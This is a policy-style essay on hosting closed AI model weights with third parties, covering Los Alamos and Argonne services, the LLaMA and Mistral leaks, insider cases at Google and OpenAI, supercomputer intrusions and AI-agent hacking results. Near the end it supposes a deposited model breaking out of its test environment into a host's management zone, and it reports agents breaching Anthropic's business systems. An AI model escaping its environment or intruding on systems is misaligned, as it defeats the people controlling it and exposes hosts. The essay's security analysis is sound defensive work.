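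Developers are also contributing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits pay for the use of a service, so a company can give them without handing over a copy of its model. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a classified cloud, set up with Amazon, to host its first Genesis Mission work. NNSA named no AI model, but the cloud could become another place for closed models inside the weapons complex.

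### Why Venado is only half a deposit

OpenAI gave closed weights to Los Alamos, a public laboratory, which runs them on the Venado supercomputer for staff at several sites. This arrangement provides the custody part of a deposit but lacks the outside research on the model. Los Alamos named studies of plutonium ageing as a use for the machine, along with other national security work. Officials there told Vox that AI might help them find safer explosives and cheaper weapon components. One listed use, effective guardrails against biological threats, could involve tests of the model itself, but the laboratory gave no details.

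Los Alamos National Laboratory has experience evaluating models. It worked with OpenAI to assess o1's reasoning. In another project with OpenAI, it planned to measure how much GPT-4o helps experts carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks. For that kind of study, researchers need people, a laboratory bench and the model's answers, but not its activations.

To complete the deposit, Los Alamos would have to admit researchers whom OpenAI had not chosen, give them an interface such as NNsight, and let them publish unfavourable results. A classified network makes all of this harder. Every researcher would need a clearance, which excludes most foreign scientists and many American ones. The laboratory would also have to review findings before they left. (Even its press releases about Venado carry the kind of number that Los Alamos gives to documents it has cleared for release.)

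A host with its own mission may also reassign the machine. Vox reports that moving Venado to the classified network cut off several scientific projects, although Los Alamos says it had always planned the move. The laboratory intends to make up for the loss with two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. A deposit agreement would therefore need to reserve machine time for outside researchers, or they could lose access for years.

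Venado is also weak evidence that developers would agree to independent study. OpenAI gained an influential user, and Axios described the deal as part of the company's effort to work with the Trump administration. Outside researchers looking for flaws in a model offer a developer neither benefit. The case does show that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own data centres when the host is secure enough and the reward large enough.

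### Argonne's shared service

Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, also part of the Energy Department, runs an AI service for more institutions. It first deployed the service in 2025 and formally launched it in May 2026. Researchers at eight other national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, can log in with their home institution's credentials, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*.

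A request goes first to a gateway, which manages traffic to avoid overloading the machines behind it. Researchers sign in through their home institution using an identity service called Globus Auth. Globus Compute then carries the request to one of Argonne's clusters, where a scheduler assigns processors and the model produces its answer. The design keeps users apart from the machines that run the model, a separation that a host of closed weights would also want.

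Dozens of users ran millions of tasks during the first deployment. In one evaluation, researchers sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished in about 40% less time than with models they set up by hand. Because Argonne holds the model files, it can also promote the service as more stable than vendor-managed models, which can change without notice.

Argonne's choice of models helps explain its openness. Michael Papka, the facility's director, told Nextgov/FCW that they included open-weight models and specialised science models, "among others". The article, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, describes the selection as commercial and in-house, but commercial models aren't necessarily closed, since companies such as Meta publish their weights. Where the weights are already public, Argonne has no developer's secret to protect and can admit anyone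 its partner laboratories vouch for.

Argonne's service was built for people who want answers from a model. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, which has no standard way to ask for activations. Researchers who want to study the internals of one of the open models can use NDIF or download the weights, but they could do neither with a closed model. A copy of Argonne's service running a closed model would therefore not give them access to its internals, which is the main reason they want a deposit.

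### Closed models in customers' own data centres

Some companies already sell closed models that run on the customer's premises. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that a customer can install in its own data centre and keep entirely offline. Since the customer controls the building, Google has to protect the weights inside the machine. It relies mainly on confidential computing, which should keep the weights unreadable even to the customer's administrators. The customer's staff send prompts and receive answers through an API.

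Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a less isolated arrangement for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud. This keeps Sandia's conversations apart from other customers' conversations, but the model stays in a data centre that Microsoft runs.

Both arrangements suit customers who want to keep their own data private and don't need to inspect the model. A deposit built on Google's pattern would have to run interpretability code inside the trusted execution environment, next to the weights, and release the results subject to a limit on outgoing data. Attestation works only if someone decides in advance which software to approve. If the developer decides, it regains some of the control that a neutral host was supposed to take away. If the host decides, the developer has to trust the host's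 judgement about code that could leak the weights.

### Breadth, depth and secrecy

| Arrangement | Weights | Users | What users can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Closed | Staff of three nuclear weapons laboratories | Answers; anything further is undisclosed |
| Argonne's service | Open-weight and in-house, among others | Researchers at nine national laboratories | Answers |
| NDIF | Open | Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator | Answers, activations, gradients and weights |
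| Gemini on Distributed Cloud | Closed | The customer's staff | Answers |

A host could keep a model's weights secret while admitting many users. Venado's users need clearances mainly because the network holds nuclear weapons data, and OpenAI was selling access to o3 to the public at the same time. People who only exchange text with a model cannot easily take its weights, so a gateway like Argonne's could serve a closed model to thousands of researchers at little more risk than ChatGPT already carries. Most of the added risk would come from intruders and the host's administrators, and it would hardly grow with the number of users.

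Each user who can see a model's internals is another insider, so the number of users matters much more at that level of access. A host could therefore let many researchers query a fixed version through a gateway and reserve the internals for a small, vetted group. Most of the larger group can already query closed models through an API, so they would gain only the assurance that the version won't change.

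## The LLaMA and Mistral leaks: insiders and approved outsiders

Vetting researchers does little to protect a model if each of them receives a copy of the weights. Meta vetted the researchers to whom it gave its LLaMA weights in early 2023, but the weights were public within days. A model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer in January 2024. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one, and arguably both, as the permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

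### What the recipients held

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, under a licence for non-commercial research. People at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case. Those it approved downloaded the weights to their own machines. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan, which let people download the weights directly from one another. The largest version takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recall those people already had.

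Every approved researcher had everything needed to run the model. Meta required an application and a licence, but after the download it could not see what recipients did with the files or cancel their access. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, complained about this lack of restrictions in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that June.

Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors combined with weak protection. That description fits Meta's part in the leak, since it did not mean to publish the weights, but somebody made the torrent on purpose. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the uploader, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one. A host that treated the leak purely as an accident would train its staff and check its settings, but would still be vulnerable to someone with access who wanted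 to share the model.

In the Mistral case, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" to Hugging Face in late January 2024. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The copy was quantised, with each weight stored less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may help a developer trace a file to its leaker but does not prevent copying.

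Mistral had chosen far fewer recipients than Meta and had a business relationship with them. But the employee had files that would run on anyone's hardware, so leaking them didn't require a break-in. No public evidence suggests that a spy or a thief seeking money was behind either leak. Background checks look for debts, criminal records and foreign ties, so they would probably have passed an enthusiast who thought good models should be public.

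### How a deposit changes the risk

Researchers who use a deposit get accounts instead of files, and according to RAND, most uses of a model don't require free read access to all its weights. The host can also close an account, whereas Meta had no way to revoke access to the LLaMA files it had given researchers.

Suppose each person who can copy a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 researchers hold the files, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the same researchers work through a host where only ten administrators can copy the files, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. In practice the risks are not independent and nobody knows the true rate, but the number of people who can copy the weights matters more than the number who use the model.

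That 10% adds to whatever risk the developer's own employees already pose. A host's administrators install software, restart machines and repair faults, and on an ordinary system they can read any file and often delete the record of it. A trusted execution environment should keep the weights from them, if it works as intended. Maintenance staff, who may work for the equipment maker, replace disks and processors. A failed disk returned to the factory with unencrypted weights on it is a leak, even if unintended, so the host would have to encrypt its disks and destroy them on site.

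Visiting researchers run their own code next to the model, and an intruder who steals one of their logins gets the same access without being vetted. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from the company Salesloft that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers used the tokens to extract large amounts of those businesses' data. A host would similarly depend on the security of laptops and email accounts at dozens of universities.

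### Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Developers face insider risk even if they never deposit weights with a host. Two recent prosecutions give some idea of this existing risk, although neither concerns the theft of weights and two cases are too few to show how often insiders steal.

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that coordinates thousands of the chips. During that period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks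 before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts but found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

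On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A host should not rely on the fear of prison to deter someone who has been offered a senior job for what they know.

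The details most useful to a host are still allegations, because a guilty verdict does not establish every claim in an indictment. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Ding pasted text from Google's files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which got past Google's leak detection system. They also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. If this is true, the door log recorded the use of Ding's badge but not who used it. Both claims appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

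Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, so an egress limit loose enough for research would have let them through in a day. The simplest protection is for the host not to hold such documents. Researchers would then have less than the fullest access level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which includes the developer's internal documentation as well as the weights.

The OpenAI case has not reached a verdict. Police arrested an engineer from the company's product team on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors allege the engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account, which says OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, roughly two days after it was installed, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say cameras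 recorded the engineer on several dates near the room, which the engineer had no authority to enter, and security staff later found a similar device in the engineer's bag.

Officials said the listening device found in an OpenAI conference room was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

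The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). One of the defence lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). A judge had refused bail in October after prosecutors pointed to apparent support from the Saudi government, including a flight that a Saudi military official booked for the engineer's family. The defence says the official is a relative by marriage, and that the engineer had earlier bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave.

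If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught the device within days, whereas Ding's uploads went on for about a year. Someone can find a physical recorder by sweeping the room. But uploads by an employee with permission to read the files look much like ordinary work, and so would many of the things a dishonest researcher might do at a host.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed published guide to what outsiders could do with each kind of access. They consulted 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops included staff from AI developers. Google, which has its own closed models to protect, supported the work, though RUSI says the views are not necessarily Google's.

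The framework lists seven categories of risk, and treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others. The paper's summary lists six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from evaluation data. The four rows that matter most to a host appear here as columns.

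| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
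| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts its permission) | Medium | – | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. It does not mean that the harm is likely. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and hope to refine them with data from real evaluations. For now the ratings are informed opinion, and several of the risks are still hypothetical.

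Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the internals is the most dangerous kind of access. That makes sense where an evaluator works on a model that customers will use, since a hidden change could reach every customer. At a research host, permission to read the internals may be more dangerous. If each experiment runs on a temporary copy, as it does at NDIF, the host can discard a researcher's changes, but the researcher still leaves with any information they have read.

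The framework also leaves out some of the people a deposit would add. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but assigns no duties to a host. The developer is responsible for every technical safeguard, and shares most of the procedures and all the contract terms with the evaluator. The "medium" rating for theft through the computing infrastructure refers to side-channel attacks, in which an evaluator infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. An administrator with full control of an unprotected machine could copy the files directly, and that risk would surely be rated "high".

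### Controls and their cost to open science

For administrators, the most valuable control is probably a two-person rule, under which nobody can open or move the weights alone. In the invented example above, ten administrators each had a 1% chance of leaking. If a leak needs two willing people, the chance that the group contains them falls from about 10% to about 0.4%. The real gain would be smaller, because colleagues can recruit each other or approve requests out of habit, and an intruder may steal two logins. The rule costs researchers little beyond slower repairs. (Designs for SL5 sites restrict staff much further.)

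A ban on bulk reading of the weights guards against leaks by researchers, as the two-person rule guards against leaks by administrators. A closed version of NDIF would need this ban anyway, and most experiments on activations can continue under it. An egress limit provides a second barrier against leaks.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions. Logs would let a host notice a researcher who probes one layer after another for no stated reason. But a full log of someone's experiments reveals unpublished ideas and embarrassing results, so the host should give the developer only evidence of suspected theft or serious danger. The host should also store the logs where the administrators whose actions they record cannot edit them.

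Accounts that expire automatically keep out visitors who have changed jobs but still have their passwords. Hurel and colleagues add hardware security keys, which make a stolen password useless on its own, and a checklist for closing access when a project ends. Expiry dates work better for a company that evaluates a model for three weeks than for a doctoral student who needs it for three years. A host could tie each account to a project and renew it after a short check. It should also let authors back in when someone disputes their findings.

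Some of the proposed contract terms would be hard for academics to accept. Hurel and colleagues list "IP non-compete clauses", which could deter anyone who studies several companies' models or might later work for one. They also want evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, which seems reasonable as long as the developer can't use this to block publication. In return, they suggest legal protection for good-faith research.

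Vetting has the biggest drawback, because it can exclude researchers entirely. A clearance requirement like the one at Los Alamos would exclude most foreign scientists. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so a university host might have to turn people away even if it trusted them. NDIF requires only a US affiliation or collaborator, which lets in foreign researchers at American universities and many abroad.

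The two prosecutions are weak evidence for a rule against foreigners, even though Ding is a Chinese national and the OpenAI engineer a Saudi one. Chhabria found too little proof that Ding meant to help China's government, and the engineer has not been convicted. According to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, the engineer's lawyers told the court that US citizenship was only weeks away, so a citizens-only rule would soon have made no difference. There is also no sign that nationality played a part in the LLaMA or Mistral leak. Checks on a person's employers, funding and undeclared business interests would have been more relevant to Ding, who was secretly running a company.

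A host that must exclude some researchers could still run code they send in, as Shevlane suggested developers might do. The researchers would first test the code on an open model, and vetted staff would check both the code and its results. Some statistical agencies already handle confidential records this way. The method works well for a planned test, such as checking whether a known probe also detects deception in a newer model, but badly for exploratory research, where researchers use each result to decide what to try next and a wait of several days between steps could turn a week's work into months.

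## Academic and national-laboratory computing centres under attack

Attackers have broken into many university and national-laboratory computing centres, and few of these centres could protect the weights of a current frontier model without large changes. They are still the obvious places to keep a deposited model, because they have processors, technical staff and long experience of running supercomputers for outside researchers.

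### The May 2020 break-ins

In May 2020 operators across Europe disconnected a series of supercomputers. ARCHER, the UK's national machine in Edinburgh, went offline on 11 May. Its manufacturer, Cray, alerted the operators to the intrusion after recognising signs of an attack that another site had warned it about, according to Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, traces the warning through Cray's German staff to the research centre in Jülich.

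Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose much smaller machine, Balena, had about 400 users. A warning about ARCHER reached Bath late on 11 May, in an email with a vague subject line. The next evening, the system administrator saw no sign that intruders had taken control of Balena. By the following afternoon, the administrator believed they had, and Bath took the machine offline. Meanwhile, Davenport had discovered that the mail system was treating the team's messages about the incident as spam.

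Other operators were offline for longer. LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview with the director of the Munich centre, describes a machine that kept running jobs while outside users could not collect the results. The Swiss national centre CSCS (2020) and Karlsruhe's KIT (2020) reported similar shutdowns. The University of Duisburg-Essen (UDE) did not bring its supercomputer back until September, according to UDE's *Information on IT Security* (2020).

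| Centre | Went offline | Users could return |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | 27 May |
| LRZ, Munich | Mid-May | After 1 June |
| KIT, Karlsruhe (two machines) | Mid-May | Mid-June |
| Duisburg-Essen | Not stated | September, with restrictions |

The operators of Isambard, a regional machine in the west of England, shut it down although they had no evidence that anyone had broken in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

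### From one stolen login to the next centre

Researchers reach these machines through SSH, a standard program for secure remote login. Typing a password for every file transfer is tedious, so many use a pair of keys instead. They copy the public key to each machine they want to reach and keep the private key to themselves. They should protect the private key with a passphrase, but SSH allows the passphrase to be empty.

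The intruders logged in with a stolen account, then exploited a flaw to become root, the administrator account that can read and change everything. They left a program called `.fonts`, which ran any command with root's powers, and another called `.low`, which removed their traces from the logs. As root, they could search other users' folders for private SSH keys that had no passphrase. SSH also keeps a list of the machines each user has contacted, and often a file of usernames and settings for them. Davenport calls these two files "the answer to a villain's prayer", because an intruder can use them to find where else a stolen key will work.

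Bath's administrators could not have fixed this weakness on their own, because they held only the users' public keys and could not check whether the private keys had passphrases or which computers held them. A deposit that used ordinary SSH keys would have the same problem with every visiting researcher.

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible or why. According to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), the security team of EGI, a European federation of research data centres, traced logins to compromised networks in Kraków and China, and found software for mining cryptocurrency in one of two linked incidents. Attackers often route their connections through other people's machines, so the logins don't show where the intruders were. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, considered the mining theory unproven, and Davenport thinks the mining may have been camouflage.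 Six years after the attacks, Davenport wrote that people without access to classified information still did not know which flaw had given the intruders root access.

It is also unclear whether the attackers took anything. On 19 May 2020 Davenport told Bath's management that there was no evidence either way. Bath could accept that answer because it did not allow sensitive data on Balena. A developer that heard the same from a weight host would have to assume that its model weights had been stolen.

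Kranzlmüller said LRZ's staff would notice at once if someone moved large amounts of data out. That offers some protection, but Edinburgh was planning to upgrade its network links to 100 gigabits per second that summer. At full speed, such a link could transfer a 2-terabyte model out in under three minutes, before anyone could react.

A patient thief could also copy the weights slowly enough to avoid notice. Kranzlmüller said the first intrusions dated from the beginning of the year, about four months before the shutdowns. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a trillion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight would take 50 days, less than half that time. An egress limit therefore has to be combined with logs that root cannot edit, since these intruders had a tool for cleaning ordinary ones.

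### Why research centres are open

Academic supercomputing depends on researchers moving between machines. Davenport counts about 40 university machines in the UK in 2020, around six regional ones and one national one. Researchers start on their own university's machine and work up to the regional and national ones. The heaviest users and their students hold accounts on as many machines as they can, so one careless user can expose several institutions.

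Researchers also write and compile their own programs on the machine, which makes an intruder's program hard to pick out. In 2020 the attackers seem to have compiled their tools on the victims' computers, so a file's digital fingerprint could differ from site to site. The processors share a file system because a large calculation needs them all to read the same data. If deposited weights were stored unencrypted on that system, anyone who gained root access could copy them.

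Updates are also slow. Installing one on Balena meant waiting for running jobs to finish, which could take a week or more, so Bath updated the machine about once a year. The company that had assembled it had gone out of business. Davenport thinks prompt updates would not have stopped this attack, which seems to have used a flaw with no available fix. But a yearly schedule leaves many known flaws unfixed.

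Centres could close some of these gaps, but doing so would make work harder for researchers. At a meeting on 26 May 2020, British research software engineers discussed whether requiring a second proof of identity at login would be overkill and "stymie research". Automated programs that move data or submit jobs can't type in a code from somebody's phone. American centres already used two-factor logins widely, and others soon followed, including ARCHER, which began to require both a password and a key. LRZ planned to admit users only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so that staff could watch more closely.

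KIT's solution would suit a deposit well. KIT at first banned SSH keys, which cut its machines off from automated research. By August it had restored them but required users to enter a one-time code, at most once an hour. For automated work it created "command keys", which need no code but can run only a single command that KIT's staff have approved. A weight host could issue keys that can only submit an experiment to the queue. Someone who stole one could still submit a harmful experiment, but could not log in and look around.

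### The 2025 SharePoint intrusion

Government laboratories have more money for security than universities and attract more capable attackers. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, at more than a hundred organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department's press secretary confirmed that the attack began to affect the department on 18 July, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025).

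Microsoft released fixes on 19 July, a day after the department was breached. The intruders also got into the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts NNSA uses, according to a trade report that ExecutiveBiz summarised. The department said the damage was limited to "a very small number of systems", which it later restored.

*Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that Microsoft had named three Chinese groups that exploited the flaws from as early as 7 July. That attribution covers the wider campaign, and Microsoft did not publicly say which of the three, if any, breached NNSA.

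The intruders are not known to have obtained sensitive or classified information from NNSA, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). The evidence is firmer for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago also hit in the campaign. A department spokesperson said that staff there quickly identified the attackers and that the attackers accessed no sensitive or classified data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025).

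SharePoint is office software, and no weapons laboratory would keep its most valuable files on an internet-facing document server. The intrusion breached the outer layer of NNSA's security but apparently did not affect the classified networks. A similar breach would still matter for a host holding deposited weights, because its office systems would contain contracts, maintenance schedules and the names of everyone with access to the weights, which would help someone plan a more serious attack.

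Classified networks have also had failures that do not appear to involve an outside attacker. In August 2025 the Energy Department settled a case against Honeywell's subsidiary in Kansas City, where people without the right clearance or a need to know had received classified information (Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025)). In September the department opened an investigation into the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara (Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025)). An isolated network protects material only if its users keep the material there, and a researcher in a hurry could move a fine-tuned copy of a model to an unapproved computer.

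### NIST's draft guidance for AI data centres

A host that wanted to do better would find little official guidance. The US standards agency NIST published a first draft in July 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson (2026) acknowledge in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that there are no established standards yet specifically for AI data centre security. They start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and divide a facility into four zones. The last column of the table applies their scheme to a deposit.

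| Zone | Purpose | In a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Checks users' identities, receives requests and moves data in and out | Research interface, egress limit |
| Computing | Trains and runs models | Model in memory, researchers' experiments |
| Data storage | Holds datasets and model files | Encrypted weights, saved activations |
| Management | Schedules work, configures machines and monitors them | Administrators' tools, logs |

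An AI data centre has the same zones as a scientific supercomputer, but their contents differ. It has many more specialised processors in each machine, and several customers may share one processor. It stores much of its data as objects, which programs fetch whole, instead of in a conventional file system. Guo and Tomlinson consider its access zone more exposed because a gateway there has to receive a constant stream of requests from outside and pass each to the right server.

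Their 14 groups of threats include several that the 2020 clean-up would not have dealt with. ARCHER's operators reset passwords and keys and restored the local file systems to their earlier state. Malicious code in firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts, can remain even after the disk is replaced. A processor that does not clear its memory after one job may leave sensitive data for the next user to read. At a weight host, that data could include pieces of the model.

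Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their work private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from users. A deposit involves the same three parties. The draft recommends checking every request as if an intruder might already be inside, and keeping data encrypted in trusted execution environments. It also notes that some high-security centres can limit the rate of data going in and out. These measures are sensible, but a developer cannot tell from a general recommendation whether a particular host has applied them well.

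The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project, even though their list of threats includes suppliers and insiders. A host could follow all their advice and still lose the weights to a bribed technician. NIST's guidance also doesn't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, so a classified laboratory would work under other rules. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026, and the text may change.

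### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

A second copy of the weights adds less risk if the host is at least as secure as the developer, so the developers' own security record matters. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Peruvian outlet Crónica Viva (*EEUU*, 2026).

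Anthropic confirmed the agents had accessed limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said they had not compromised its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic's monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the agents the same day.

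The Cathedral case resembles the SharePoint intrusion, since in both the attackers entered through third-party office software and the most valuable material was elsewhere. A university supercomputer doesn't have that separation. The intruders in 2020 broke into the research machines themselves, where the weights would be. But the Cathedral case is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's weights are protected, because it isn't clear whether the agents tried to reach them.

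Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rating of its current security on RAND's scale. Before releasing its Astra models, OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up testing of its security controls, but it did not name a level. A host therefore has no public benchmark to match, and a developer would have to disclose its level privately before the two could agree on what "at least as secure" means.

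### Attackers with AI

Cathedral's agents are an example of a wider change. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

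By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten a much harder test called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test is a simulated network with stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

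The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop public users from hacking with them, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. Real software has also proved harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on actual programs and devices, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

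Even so, at this price more people could attack a research centre. At $50 a run, attacking each of Britain's 40 or so university machines once would cost about $2,000 in computing. Real attempts would surely cost more and fail more often, but in 2020 a campaign on that scale required people with the skill and time to work through the centres one by one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

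Safeguards on the public versions will delay this for some attackers, but not for a state with its own models. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by only 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

Active defence probably matters most here, and AISI's test left it out. Anthropic's staff stopped Cathedral's agents on the day they got in. The egress limit determines whether that is fast enough to save a model. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day and the host stops a thief within a day, the thief gets at most 0.5% of a 2-terabyte model, but may get all of it if there is no limit. Few universities can pay people to watch a network at night, so they would depend more on the limit.

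The deposited model could itself attack the host. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among a data centre's insiders. Researchers would often want to study a model with its refusals trained away, and would run it next to the machines that hold the weights. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities might get from its test environment into the management zone, either because a user told it to or in pursuit of some other task. The host would need internal barriers designed to stop this, which no academic centre had reason to build in 2020.

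### Three kinds of centre on RAND's scale

Nobody appears to have rated a research centre on RAND's scale, but the incidents and the usual design of these centres make a rough rating possible.

| Kind of centre | Rough level today | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| University supercomputer | SL1 to SL2 | Shared files, many outside accounts, slow updates |
| Unclassified laboratory machine | SL2, with parts of SL3 | Internet access, open research use |
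| Classified laboratory network | SL3, possibly SL4 | Insiders, no public evidence of hardware limits on output |

The 2020 intruders may have been more capable than the professional opportunists whom SL2 should stop, since they seem to have known of a flaw that was not yet public. But anyone who found an unprotected key could have taken the first step. Many centres have since closed that route by requiring a second proof of identity, which is a good reason to rate the better ones at SL2. SL3 requires software that makes it hard even for authorised people to copy weights, whereas general-purpose academic machines usually let their users copy files easily.

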